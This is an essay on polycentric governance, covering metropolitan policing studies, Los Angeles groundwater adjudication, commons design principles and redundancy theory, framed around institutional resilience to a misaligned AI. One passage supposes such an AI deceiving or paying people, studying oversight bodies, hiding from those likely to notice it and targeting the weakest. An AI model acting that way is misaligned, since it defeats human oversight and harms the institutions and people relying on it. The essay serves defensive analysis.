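# Polycentric governance and institutional resilience to a fast, hostile AI

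## What is polycentric governance, and what is claimed for it?

Polycentric governance is governance by many decision centres. A decision centre is any body that can make and carry out its own decisions within some domain, such as a city council, a court, a national agency, a firm or a fishing cooperative. The centres are formally independent and their responsibilities overlap, but they take account of one another under rules that bind them all. In monocentric governance, by contrast, one office has the final say over making, enforcing and changing the rules. The idea of polycentric governance grew out of arguments about American cities. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023) describes its later use in studies of water basins, marine ecosystems and climate policy.

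### The dispute over metropolitan government

In the middle of the twentieth century, a large American metropolitan area usually had no single government. Cities, counties, special districts (local bodies with a single task, such as supplying water) and state and federal agencies each governed part of it. Reformers who campaigned for "efficiency and economy" saw this as disorder, and saw waste where two agencies did similar work in the same place. They wanted to merge the local units into one government for each region. Their view lasted, and the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987) describes analysts who had warned citizens for decades about "fragmentation" and urged them to consolidate.

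The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout rejected the diagnosis in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They objected that the reformers had concluded that jurisdictions wasted money simply because they overlapped, without looking at what the agencies did. Ostrom later gave the example of the FBI, which works in cities that have their own police forces without necessarily duplicating what those forces do.

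Part of the argument relied on a distinction between providing a service and producing it. A town council can decide how much mosquito control its residents want, tax them for it, and hire the county or a private contractor to do the spraying. Small governments can then get the savings of large-scale operation without merging, which makes the efficiency case for consolidation much weaker. Ostrom and colleagues held that different services need organisations of different sizes, so they were not defending small government as such. They also conceded in a footnote that cooperation and competition among local governments can do harm and may require some central decision on behalf of the whole area.

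In their definition, "polycentric" refers to many centres of decision-making that are "formally independent of each other". Whether those centres also form a system is an empirical question. They do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to central mechanisms to settle their conflicts. McGinnis (2015), in the working draft *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, uses this passage to argue that the definition should not include an orderly outcome, because nobody can presume one.

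Looking back a decade later, Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, spelled out three conditions that such a system must meet if it is to perform efficiently:

- Units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with, so that a body responsible for a river, say, has authority over the whole river.
- The units develop cooperative arrangements for joint activities that benefit all of them.
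- Some other decision-making arrangement exists to process and resolve conflicts among the units.

He did not assume that actual systems meet these conditions. His claim, which is often overstated, was that before looking at a particular case, nobody has grounds to expect overlapping governments to do worse than a merged one.

### Order without a commander

The word "polycentric" came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who worried in the 1940s about the planning of science. Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, describes a British movement that wanted to direct research towards practical social needs. Polanyi responded by asking how order comes about. He distinguished directed order, in which a superior assigns each member a place, as an officer does with soldiers on parade, from spontaneous order, in which members act on their own judgement and adjust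 to what others have done. Producers in a market respond to prices that other producers' decisions have moved. A common law judge reads earlier judgments and adds one that later judges must consider, and a scientist chooses a problem in light of what colleagues have published.

Polanyi thought that planning suits a small number of units, while large numbers of units can only order themselves by mutual adjustment. By 1948 he had quantified this. He argued that a central body has only 1/n of the administrative power needed to run an industrial economy of n productive units, so central control of 100,000 businesses would cut the rate of production to one hundred-thousandth. The fraction is hard to take literally, but the underlying worry that a single centre runs out of capacity to process decisions survives in the later theory. Vincent Ostrom added that subordinates shade their reports to please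 their superiors, so the centre loses information as well as time.

Jacobs questions Polanyi's favourite example, science. It has no commander, but its unofficial leaders decide appointments, publications and funding, and they can speed up or hold back a whole line of research. A system can therefore lack central direction and still leave its members little room to differ. Formally independent agencies or firms may also have little room to differ.

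Polanyi did not apply the idea to government itself. He thought markets and courts could order themselves within a framework that some ultimate authority upholds. Ostrom wanted to extend the idea to government. Polanyi's elements adjust to one another within "a general system of rules", and Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected this part of the concept. Traders cannot adjust to one another for long if nobody enforces property and contract, and cities that share a river or an air basin are in much the same position. Since 1972, the full concept has therefore included overarching rules, meaning the rules that bind all the centres and the means of enforcing them.

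This raises an old puzzle, since the bodies that enforce the rules must also be bound by them. Thomas Hobbes concluded that there can be no law unless somebody stands above it. Ostrom found a different answer in the *Federalist* essays, in which Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the American constitution. The powers of government are divided among several bodies, each able to block the others. The ordinary government does not hold the power to amend the constitution, and citizens can bring officials before independent courts. Officials in one body then have both the means and a motive to hold officials in another to the rules, so the system needs no special enforcer. But it needs citizens willing to challenge officials and accept punishment if they lose, and it works largely through vetoes and litigation, which are slow.

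### Smog over Pasadena

A case from the 1961 article helps distinguish polycentric governance from several things that resemble it. Carlisle (2018) recounts in *Governing Complexity* that the city of Pasadena could not control its smog because its boundaries did not take in enough of the weather and human activity that produced it. Counties in the Los Angeles region organised air pollution control districts that covered many cities. When the counties also proved too small, California took on a growing share of the work.

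If the region had contained only its cities, each regulating its own chimneys and ignoring the others, it would have been fragmented. A fragmented system has many centres, which may or may not share rules or adjust to one another. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, place the "uncoordinated, polycentric mess" at one end of a spectrum and polycentric governance at the other, with actual arrangements somewhere between. An analyst therefore cannot tell fragmentation from polycentric governance by counting agencies.

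Under decentralisation, by contrast, a state smog bureau might open a branch in each city and let the branches make most decisions, but keep the power to overrule any of them. Whether a system is polycentric or only decentralised depends on practice more than on statute, since a central government can grant local bodies independence and then steer them through financial incentives and burdensome reporting requirements. Carlisle takes this point from earlier work on river and fishery management.

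Federalism comes closer to polycentric governance, because states in a federation hold powers that the national government cannot simply take back. But a federation may consist only of localities within states and states within a nation. A polycentric system also has bodies that cross those boundaries to deal with a single problem, such as a smog district whose borders follow the air basin. Under anarchy, a city with a profitable refinery could ignore the district, the county and the state, because no rule would bind it and no court would hear Pasadena's complaint.

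### The advantages

Natural resource researchers took up the idea in the 1990s, after Elinor Ostrom's work on commons (resources that many people use and can deplete, and from which it is hard to exclude users). They were less interested in cheap public services than in sustaining fisheries and aquifers, so the advantages claimed for polycentric governance changed. Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby organised these advantages into a model in which a polycentric system has two core attributes. It has multiple, overlapping decision centres with some autonomy, and these centres choose to take account of one another when they act, through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution.

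Around that core the model sets seven enabling conditions, features that may be necessary for the advantages or may merely help:

- The centres use diverse rules and policies.
- They exist at different levels and across political boundaries.
- Their authority extends as far as the problem does.
- Generally applicable rules and norms structure their conduct.
- They have forums or other links for deliberation and learning.
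- Mechanisms exist for holding them to account.
- They can settle conflicts by a variety of formal and informal means.

Vincent Ostrom made general rules part of the definition of polycentric governance, but here they are a condition for its success. The difference may matter little for a fishery, but Ostrom's stricter definition is better for judging whether a collection of bodies is polycentric at all, because without the rules any group of agencies that watch one another would qualify.

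Commons scholars most often cite adaptation as the advantage of polycentric governance. Many centres can try different rules at the same time, and although most of the attempts may well fail, the other centres can drop what failed and copy what worked. A single authority would have to run the same trials one after another. The argument assumes that the centres keep using different rules, so that there are still results to compare, and that they share those results, so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes.

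Another claimed advantage is fit to local conditions. The argument starts from systems whose parts run mostly on their own but still affect one another, such as lagoons within a larger coastal sea. A village council can respond quickly to what happens in its lagoon and knows which rules its fishers will accept, but a fish stock that migrates past three other villages has to be managed by a larger body. A mixture of small and large centres can in principle do both.

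The claim about lower risk rests on redundancy, meaning that more than one body can perform the same function. Elinor Ostrom gave the example, which Carlisle reproduces, of a coast with a series of inshore fisheries, where any policy change has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each regulate a stretch, the chance that all three fail together is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. In general, if n independent authorities each fail with probability p, the chance that they all fail is pⁿ.

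The multiplication is valid only if one authority's failure does not make another's more likely. The example leaves out the chance that at least one of the n authorities fails, which under the same assumptions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three authorities this is about 27 per cent, against 10 per cent for the single agency. Dividing the coast therefore makes it less likely that the whole coast fails, but more likely that some part of it does. For fish stocks this is usually worthwhile, because a healthy stretch can supply the lessons, and perhaps the fish, to restore a ruined one.

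The literature makes two further claims that do not have their own column in the model. One is that polycentric governance helps detect errors. *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges* (Thiel, 2017) reports the view that built-in redundancy can minimise and correct errors in governance, an idea that owes much to the political scientist Martin Landau's defence of back-up systems. This mechanism differs from the one in the fisheries example, where several bodies act in different places and some of them get it right. In error detection, several bodies look at the same thing, and one notices what another missed or had reasons not to report.

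The other is resistance to capture, in which a decision centre comes to serve someone other than the people it is meant to serve. An interest group may find it harder to take over several levels of government than one, and if it does take over one centre, citizens can appeal to another. Vincent Ostrom similarly expected that coalitions formed under varied rules and vetoes would be too unstable to dominate for long. Some evidence points the other way. Carlisle cites Evan Lieberman's research on infectious disease control in the Eastern Cape of South Africa, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Citizens could not tell whom to blame, and officials had strong incentives to leave the work to others. Powerful actors can also take over the forums through which centres are supposed to learn from one another.

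### Definitions, predictions and hopes

Thiel distinguishes the concept of polycentricity, which describes an arrangement, from normative theory about why the arrangement is desirable and positive theory about cause and effect. The distinction is useful because advocates easily move from one to another. A system is polycentric if it has many centres, formal independence, overlap, mutual adjustment and shared rules. Establishing that a system has these five features does not show how well it works.

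Adaptation, fit, lower risk and error detection are predictions, and Carlisle found a case in Palau, an island nation in the western Pacific, where they turned out partly false. He interviewed 103 people about small-scale fishing on the country's Northern Reef, where control had passed from local communities to a mixture of community, state, national and international bodies. The change brought in higher levels of government but weakened local autonomy and traditional chiefs, and governance did not work better as it became more polycentric. One case cannot refute a general theory, but this one does rule out the claim that a polycentric structure produces the benefits by itself. Most of the early evidence for the benefits comes from studies of policing and water.

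Carlisle and Gruby call a polycentric system "functional" if it has the capacity to deliver adaptation, fit and lower risk. Functional systems therefore have these advantages by definition, so the model is not evidence for or against the claim that polycentric governance provides them. The testable part is the link between the enabling conditions and the results, and Carlisle and Gruby say that meeting every condition does not guarantee the results.

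The claim that polycentric systems resist capture is a prediction, but the literature offers little support for it. On the related question of accountability, Carlisle judges that research has not gone far enough to yield general strategies. I would class the two largest claims as hopes rather than predictions. The first is that independent bodies, left to adjust to each other, will arrive at a social order that protects liberty and self-government. The second is that they will keep enforcing the shared rules against one another when doing so harms their own interests. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, treats the full combination of structure, process and good outcome as an ideal that real systems only approximate. He lists six ways they tend to fall short, including structural inequities, high complexity, coordination failures and a bias towards incremental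 change.

### Resilience, and the threat in question

Advocates often group several of these claims under the word resilience. Here it means a system's capacity to absorb a shock, reorganise and keep performing its main functions. It is a property of the whole system, so some centres may collapse without a loss of resilience if others take over their work. It also differs from the ability to improve over time. A fishery whose managers refine the rules every season may still not survive one very bad month. A society's main functions include supplying food, power and medical care, and keeping the ability to correct its own institutions, without which nobody could reorganise after a shock.

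The shock is a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. We assume it can act through computer networks and through people whom it persuades, deceives or pays. Because it is new, the bodies that face it have few past cases to show them which signs matter. It can also act strategically by studying the centres, hiding from those most likely to notice it, approaching whichever is weakest, and changing its plan once one of them responds. Poachers and polluters do some of this too, so the older evidence has some relevance, but they mostly do it over seasons and years, in front of neighbours and inspectors who have seen it before. A misaligned AI may move within hours or days, which might not give a group of agencies time to meet, let alone compare the results of their separate policies and copy the best one.

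## What did the studies of police, water and shared resources find?

Reformers expected one large agency to give better service for less money than several small ones. Starting in 1970, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested this claim on police departments, at a time when national commissions recommended eliminating most small departments.

### Matched neighbourhoods

Ostrom's team compared neighbourhoods that had police departments of different sizes but were similar in housing density, home ownership and the age, income and race of their residents. The researchers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether the police had helped them and how fast, and whether officers had stopped them. They also asked residents to rate the police for honesty, fairness and the general quality of their work. Comparing crime figures would have settled little, because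 big cities and small towns differ in wealth and density, and police departments record crime in different ways. Departments also sometimes change how they record crime when they expect outsiders to judge them by the numbers. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarises the results.

The first study compared three independent towns next to Indianapolis (Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence) with three neighbourhoods just across the city line. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. Each town had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 police officers, while the Indianapolis department had more than 1,100 officers for nearly half a million people. The Indianapolis department did no better than the town departments on any indicator. Residents of the city neighbourhoods suffered more crime and reported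 less help, slower responses and less follow-up from the police. They were also less likely to call the department's work outstanding.

The findings on cost were less clear. The towns spent an average of $12.76 a head on police. Indianapolis spent $21.33 a head across the whole city, but the researchers estimated that it spent only $10.72 a head in the three neighbourhoods in the study. The towns got better service than these neighbourhoods, but spent about a fifth more. Whitaker and colleagues drew no conclusion about which type of department was more efficient.

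Other researchers repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville and got the same result on effectiveness. Officers stopped residents at almost the same rate in each matched set of neighbourhoods, which is evidence against the suspicion that small forces win approval by going easy on local people. In Grand Rapids the small departments were also cheaper. The widest gap in spending was around Chicago. *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, by Ostrom and Whitaker, compared the small police departments of two poor Black villages with the city's policing of three similar Chicago neighbourhoods. The city spent about 14 times as much per head, but its residents were no more likely to report good experiences with the police and somewhat less likely to rate them well.

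The 1972 St. Louis study was larger, covering 44 neighbourhoods and departments of three sizes. For each size, the table gives the share of neighbourhoods that did better than the average of all 44.

| Measure | 10 or fewer officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24 neighbourhoods) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11 neighbourhoods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents had been victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
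| More residents had received help from the police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
| More residents said police responded very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents rated the police as outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| More residents strongly agreed that police were honest | 56% | 58% | 9% |
| More residents strongly agreed that police treated all equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |
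| Police spending per head | $7.20 to $20.56 | $12.78 to $36.87 | $19.29 to $52.17 |

These figures do not support a rule that smaller is better. The smallest departments did well on crime and equal treatment but poorly on help and speed, where medium-sized ones led. Large departments came first on one measure: their residents were the least likely to know someone the police had mistreated. The city and county departments served all 11 neighbourhoods in the last column, so its figures may reflect those two organisations more than the effect of size.

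Whitaker and colleagues suggested two possible causes. Small departments put a larger share of their staff on patrol, where officers meet residents and learn what worries them, while Indianapolis put more into detectives and supervisors. Small departments also have fewer layers of command, so information is less likely to get lost between them, which was one of Vincent Ostrom's concerns about hierarchy. The researchers planned to test these hypotheses by observing patrol officers in more than 20 departments.

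The national evidence was more mixed than the local comparisons. Ostrom and Parks re-analysed a survey from the 1960s and found that larger jurisdictions tended to have worse service and to spend more for a given level of service. Metropolitan areas with more jurisdictions per 100,000 inhabitants did better. But when Ostrom and Parks used the total number of jurisdictions instead, the results gave some support to the reformers, especially on cost.

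The team then studied 80 metropolitan areas. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, a 1978 article by Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker examined four assumptions about small police departments: that they offer an incomplete range of services, waste staff on separate administrations, dominate the delivery of services such as patrol, and are less effective than large departments. The researchers found that two departments seldom provided the same service to the same residents. Areas with many separate patrol forces got more output from the same resources. For support services such as radio communication and crime laboratories, the more efficient areas had only a few producers.

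This fits the 1961 argument that different services need organisations of different sizes. It does not support the claims about redundancy, because departments that rarely serve the same people have little chance to catch each other's mistakes. The police studies are evidence for a division of labour among agencies, and they undermine the charge of wasteful duplication largely because they found so little duplication.

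### The basins under Los Angeles

Pumpers who draw on the same aquifer affect one another more than neighbouring police forces do, because every well reduces the water available to the rest. In West Basin, a coastal aquifer in Los Angeles County, users pumped out water faster than it was replenished, so seawater seeped in and turned the remaining water salty. Nordman explains that no community had a reason to cut back while its neighbours kept pumping. In her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), Elinor Ostrom compared the pumpers to robber barons, who seize whatever they can reach and hold on to it.

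The decision centres here were city utilities, private water companies and oil companies. They met every month in a private water association, and by 1946 the basin's water managers accepted that no agency could end the overpumping alone. But the association was voluntary and could not force cuts on a member that refused or a pumper that never joined, so they needed a court to do it.

In a groundwater adjudication, a court decides how much water each user may take from a basin. The users of several Los Angeles basins deliberately sought adjudication. In a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (2017), the political scientist William Blomquist explained that political boundaries do not match aquifers, and that a lawsuit could create a rule-making body with the same boundaries as the basin. The pumpers were thus creating a government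 that met Vincent Ostrom's condition about scale, which no existing city or county did. The courts had the latitude to help them because the California Supreme Court had held in 1938 that a trial court in a water case could work out "a fair and just solution, if one can be worked out".

Agreement took a long time. Pasadena sued Alhambra and other users of the Raymond Basin in 1937 (Blomquist, 2016). A referee studied the basin for the court and reported in 1943, and the parties presented an agreement that year. The trial court issued its judgment in 1944, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed it in 1949, 12 years after the suit began. The West Basin case ran from 1945 to 1964. Pumpers there objected to the referee's first report and had to settle for an interim agreement while they negotiated. Judgments followed for the Central Basin in 1965 and the Main San Gabriel Basin in 1968 (Water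 Education Foundation, 2020), the last of them more than 30 years after the first suit. Blomquist adds that experience from one basin informed later cases and sometimes led to changes in earlier judgments. Polycentric theory predicts this kind of learning between centres, and here it took decades.

A court judgment could limit pumping but not refill the aquifer, so the pumpers went to the state legislature, and then to the voters, to create a replenishment district that could charge for pumping and spend the money on putting water back. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Los Angeles Basin Groundwater Adjudication Summary* names the Water Replenishment District of Southern California alongside a management board for the Raymond Basin, the county's public works department and the Metropolitan Water District. The cities and companies stayed independent, but each had an annual pumping allocation that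 a court would enforce.

The arrangement kept seawater from ruining the basin. But Ostrom criticized it in her dissertation, finding that it had not led producers to take full account of the costs they imposed on others. Her fellow student Louis Weschler studied an adjacent basin where users had chosen different institutions for a similar problem, and that basin survived too. The two cases show that local users can solve such a problem without a single authority over all of them, but not that one particular structure was responsible. The users still depended on the state's courts and legislature at each important step.

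Groundwater litigation has become faster since then, but it is still slow. California streamlined the procedure in 2015. The first comprehensive case under the new rules concerned the Las Posas Valley, north-west of Los Angeles. JD Supra's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment in California’s First Comprehensive Groundwater Adjudication* describes its conclusion within five years as relatively swift. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on 5 March 2026. O’Melveny's *Las Posas Valley Groundwater Adjudication* (2026) explains that the court also barred opponents from using the state's environmental review law, or its limits on local charges, to challenge basin management under a court-appointed manager. This removes two sources of delay, but also two outside checks on the manager.

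### Rules that lasting commons share

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) drew on many cases besides West Basin, including irrigation systems, forests and fisheries that their users had managed successfully over long periods. The specific rules varied too much for her to recommend one set, but she found broader regularities and proposed eight "design principles". They rest on the idea that people will limit their use of a shared resource if they trust others to do the same, and they describe conditions under which that trust can grow.

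Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies. They took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded for each whether a principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. They split three of the principles in two. A case fits a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. The last column shows how strongly meeting the principle was associated with success, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

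| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 53 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 29 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Rules suited to local conditions | 25 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 | 0.47 |
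| 4A. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 50 | 13 | 0.59 |
| 4B. Monitors are users, or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to resolve conflicts | 32 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 7. Government accepts the users' right to organise | 35 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 34 | 17 | 0.26 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The last one, "nested enterprises", matters most for polycentric governance. It means that small organisations work inside larger ones. For instance, farmers on one branch of a canal may run that branch while a wider body divides water among the branches. Cox and colleagues found less support for this principle than for any other, and it was the only one whose association with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.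 Principle 7, which also concerns relations between levels of government, had the next weakest association.

Of the 28 cases in which monitors answered to the users, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without such monitors. Nested cases also succeeded more often, with 27 successes out of 40, compared with 4 out of 11 for cases without nesting. But 13 of the 20 failures had nested organisations too. Eleven cases without nesting are too few to justify dismissing it, but the counts do suggest that layers of government are a poor substitute for local monitors who answer to the users.

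Two forests in Nepal show why accountable monitors might matter so much. The users of one forest hired two guards and paid them from household contributions. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people were beginning to take too much timber from the second forest.

Other evidence on guards is a reason not to read the table as a list of causes. In the Kumaon Himalaya, forests whose users hired a guard for more months of the year were in better condition. A statistical study of 95 community forests in India found the opposite and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Cause and effect could be reversed for other principles too, since a community that cooperates well for some unrelated reason may find it easier to keep up rules, meetings and penalties.

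Critics have questioned how widely the principles apply. Herders in the Sahel manage with overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go, which fits poorly with the principle of clear boundaries. Other critics point to communities where everyone has the right to help make the rules but a few powerful people control the outcome. Cox and colleagues found that most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, and that the empirical studies were fairly supportive. But they worked at Indiana University and drew partly on the library of its workshop, where Ostrom's research programme had developed. They also accepted each author's judgement of whether a principle was present and whether the community had succeeded.

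### Benefits and harms across 179 articles

The design principles concern communities that manage a common resource, and only some of those communities belong to a polycentric system. Baldwin, Andreas Thiel, Michael McGinnis and Elke Kellner reviewed the research on polycentric governance itself. They began with 302 publications from 2006 to 2020, kept 179 empirical articles, and closely analysed the 112 that examined how polycentric governance works or performs. Water and climate were the most common subjects.

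The reviewers had hoped to compare causes and outcomes across these articles, but could not because authors often left their variables undefined and only 33 articles stated a hypothesis or proposition. They instead collected the findings that authors had emphasised in the articles' conclusions.

Of the claimed benefits, experimentation and learning had the most support, from nearly a dozen studies. At least five studies noted that learning depends on links between the centres. At least three found that local bodies had devised rules suited to local conditions, and several found that the public saw decisions as more legitimate. Several also reported better resilience to outside shocks, though usually only if the centres coordinated well and exchanged information. Where authority was dispersed without such arrangements, the system did not adapt. No study directly tested whether a polycentric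 system builds up a stock of past solutions to draw on later.

The studies reported the harms about as often. At least 12 found high coordination costs, and at least 8 found weak accountability. At least 7 described the exclusion of marginalised groups, often in poorer countries where outside reforms had pushed aside local authorities. At least 4 found that powerful actors could manipulate the system for private gain, while 2 suggested that polycentric governance could help prevent such capture. Some described vetoes that slowed decisions, but one argued that having several bodies had helped break a stalemate.

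These are counts of studies, so they don't show how often polycentric systems succeed. But researchers have seen most of the benefits and most of the harms in practice, which rules out both extreme positions. The condition attached to resilience is especially important because it makes the benefit depend on communication between the centres rather than on how many there are.

### Decline, and the missing years

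Baldwin and her co-authors consider the neglect of time a bigger gap than any of these. Most of the studies covered two years or less. Adaptation and decay both take longer than that, so researchers can easily mistake a declining system for a stable one in a short study.

The few longer studies suggest several ways polycentric systems go wrong. Lobster fishers in Maine could change their rules when they saw poor results, but this feedback was weaker in Nova Scotia, and governance of the fishery there declined. Around the Great Barrier Reef, a series of small changes left the system less able to adapt, though nobody had intended their combined effect. Old arrangements can also become hard to change, and a historical study of water governance found this especially true where many bodies had an interest in keeping them.

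Biddle and Baehler followed two American water systems over several decades. New York City's system became an international model of cooperation, while the one in Flint, Michigan, became notorious in the mid-2010s for errors and neglect. Both operated within the same federal structure of overlapping national, state and local authority. Biddle and Baehler traced much of the difference to the attitudes and conduct of political leaders, who reshaped the institutions for better or worse. Knowing which agencies held which powers would therefore have done little to predict what happened in Flint.

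Researchers have recently turned to what governments must supply for such systems to work. *The State-reinforced self-governance framework* (DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah, 2025) builds on a project on six American river basins in which the responsible bodies had failed to adapt. In each basin, the law had left key participants short of authority, clear responsibility or resources. DeCaro and colleagues conclude that governments can strengthen self-government by authorising it, paying for it or requiring the parties to work together, and can just as easily obstruct it. The paper uses cases to illustrate its framework but does not test whether systems with this support do better. DeCaro and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand how the capacity to adapt turns into resilience. The river basin findings are consistent with the Los Angeles case, where the pumpers'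 agreement needed a court's backing.

### Slow threats and survivable mistakes

Most of this research measured cost, public satisfaction or the condition of a resource. Those measures were sensible for deciding whether to merge police departments or how to share an aquifer, but we can learn little from them about performance in an emergency, when average service matters less than whether anyone notices the danger and has the power to act.

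The mistakes were also survivable. A town with a bad police force can replace its chief. West Basin's pumpers spent 19 years in litigation while salt water threatened their wells, but the basin was still usable at the end. The communities in these studies had to survive their mistakes to learn from them.

Seawater moves into an aquifer according to the pressure underground, so a court order that raises the water level will hold it back without provoking a new line of attack, as it might from an opponent that plans. Fishers and farmers look for ways round the rules, but most of them also want the fishery or the canal to last, so their neighbours can bargain with them.

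Criminals come closer to a planning opponent, but the police studies have an important gap because their design cannot separate crime that a department prevented from crime that it moved next door. The Indianapolis neighbourhoods lay directly beside the towns. If heavy patrols in Speedway sent burglars across the city line, the survey would have recorded less crime in Speedway and more in Indianapolis, and both changes would have made the small department look better.

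Successful cases may also be over-represented. Ostrom derived the design principles from systems that had lasted. Cox and colleagues included failures, but only those that some researcher had found worth writing about, and Baldwin and her co-authors suspect a similar bias in their own sample. Even a long record of success may be weak evidence of how a system will handle a new kind of threat. Cox and colleagues had to code some communities twice, once for the past, when they had managed a resource well, and once for the present, when they were struggling with new disturbances such as the arrival of a timber market.

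## Why might several agencies catch errors that one would miss?

The police studies could not test whether agencies catch each other's mistakes. The case for letting two agencies do the same job comes from a different literature. In his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau borrowed from engineers the idea that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts.

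### Landau's defence of duplication

Landau was answering administrators who wanted one unit for each task, no overlap, and a precise connection from each unit to the next. Such an organisation works only if every unit works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on American military procurement that quotes Landau at length, shows how quickly the risk of failure grows. If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Managers then have to spend heavily to make every step nearly perfect. If each step instead had an equally reliable back-up that failed independently of it, the process would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

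Landau also objected that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*). He saw every plan as an experiment. An agency that follows a single plan has no control group, so it cannot tell whether another plan would have done better. He therefore wanted agencies to pursue several competing strategies at the same time, and to keep them separate so that the results could be meaningfully compared.

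The blog gives the example of rocket launch prices. The US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it had no way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX developed a rocket that could reach low orbit for under $100 million. The two prices may not cover comparable launches, but the example shows how an outside comparison can reveal a mistake that internal checking could not have found.

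Landau's two arguments require different things of a second agency. A back-up only has to work when the original fails. But for one agency to expose another's error, somebody has to compare their findings and decide which is right, and much of what follows depends on how they do that.

The view that duplication is waste persisted for decades after Landau's article. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, notes that American law requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, to search every year for duplicate programmes and recommend mergers. In early 2011 the office counted 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality, 80 to promote economic development and 47 for job training, and found more than a dozen agencies responsible for food safety.

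### What the engineers proved

Elinor Ostrom's fisheries example relies on a standard engineering formula, in which n independent units that each fail with probability p will all fail with probability pⁿ. If each unit fails 20 per cent of the time, two units fail together 4 per cent of the time and three units 0.8 per cent. Each extra unit costs about as much as the last but divides the remaining risk by five. Landau stated the general rule that reliability grows geometrically as redundancy grows arithmetically.

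Aviation relies on multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that the American regulator expects a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is far more reliable than engineers can demonstrate in a laboratory. They can, however, show that a part has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, install two of them, and calculate a one in a hundred million chance that both fail. Downer adds that real failures happen more often than such calculations predict, partly because of common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate units.

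Landau traced the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer out of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's problem was harder than the one pⁿ describes. Farnam Street quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who took up Landau's argument and used the example of a car with two brake circuits. Each circuit can stop the car by itself, so if one fails the driver can still stop, and nobody has to work out which circuit was right. But if two computers give different answers to the same sum, the user knows that at least one is wrong but not which.

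In *Probabilistic Logics*, published in 1956, von Neumann's solution was to feed the same data into three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them gave. If each machine errs with probability η, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two machines err or when all three do:

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

If three computers each err 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the majority answer is used, that answer is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. This usefully halves the error rate, but the rate would be 0.8 per cent if one correct computer were enough. Government agencies that assess a threat are usually in the same position as the computers, because when one reports danger and another reports none, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

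Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, point out that a majority vote of three units is no better than a single unit if each unit works less than half the time. In fact, it is worse. If three agencies each independently overlook a new kind of threat 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them will overlook it 64.8 per cent of the time. If one agency's warning is enough, the threat will be missed only 21.6 per cent of the time, because all three agencies would have to overlook it.

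The stage at which work is duplicated also matters. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that had to run for as long as it would take, on average, to break down, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of finishing. Running three complete copies and taking a vote at the end would lower that chance to about 31 per cent. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and taking a vote after each would raise it to 95 per cent if the voting circuits never failed. With realistic voting circuits, the designers would need 67 modules and a little over three times the original equipment. Although agencies are not circuits, the result suggests that a second opinion at each stage of an investigation may be worth more than two complete investigations compared only at the end.

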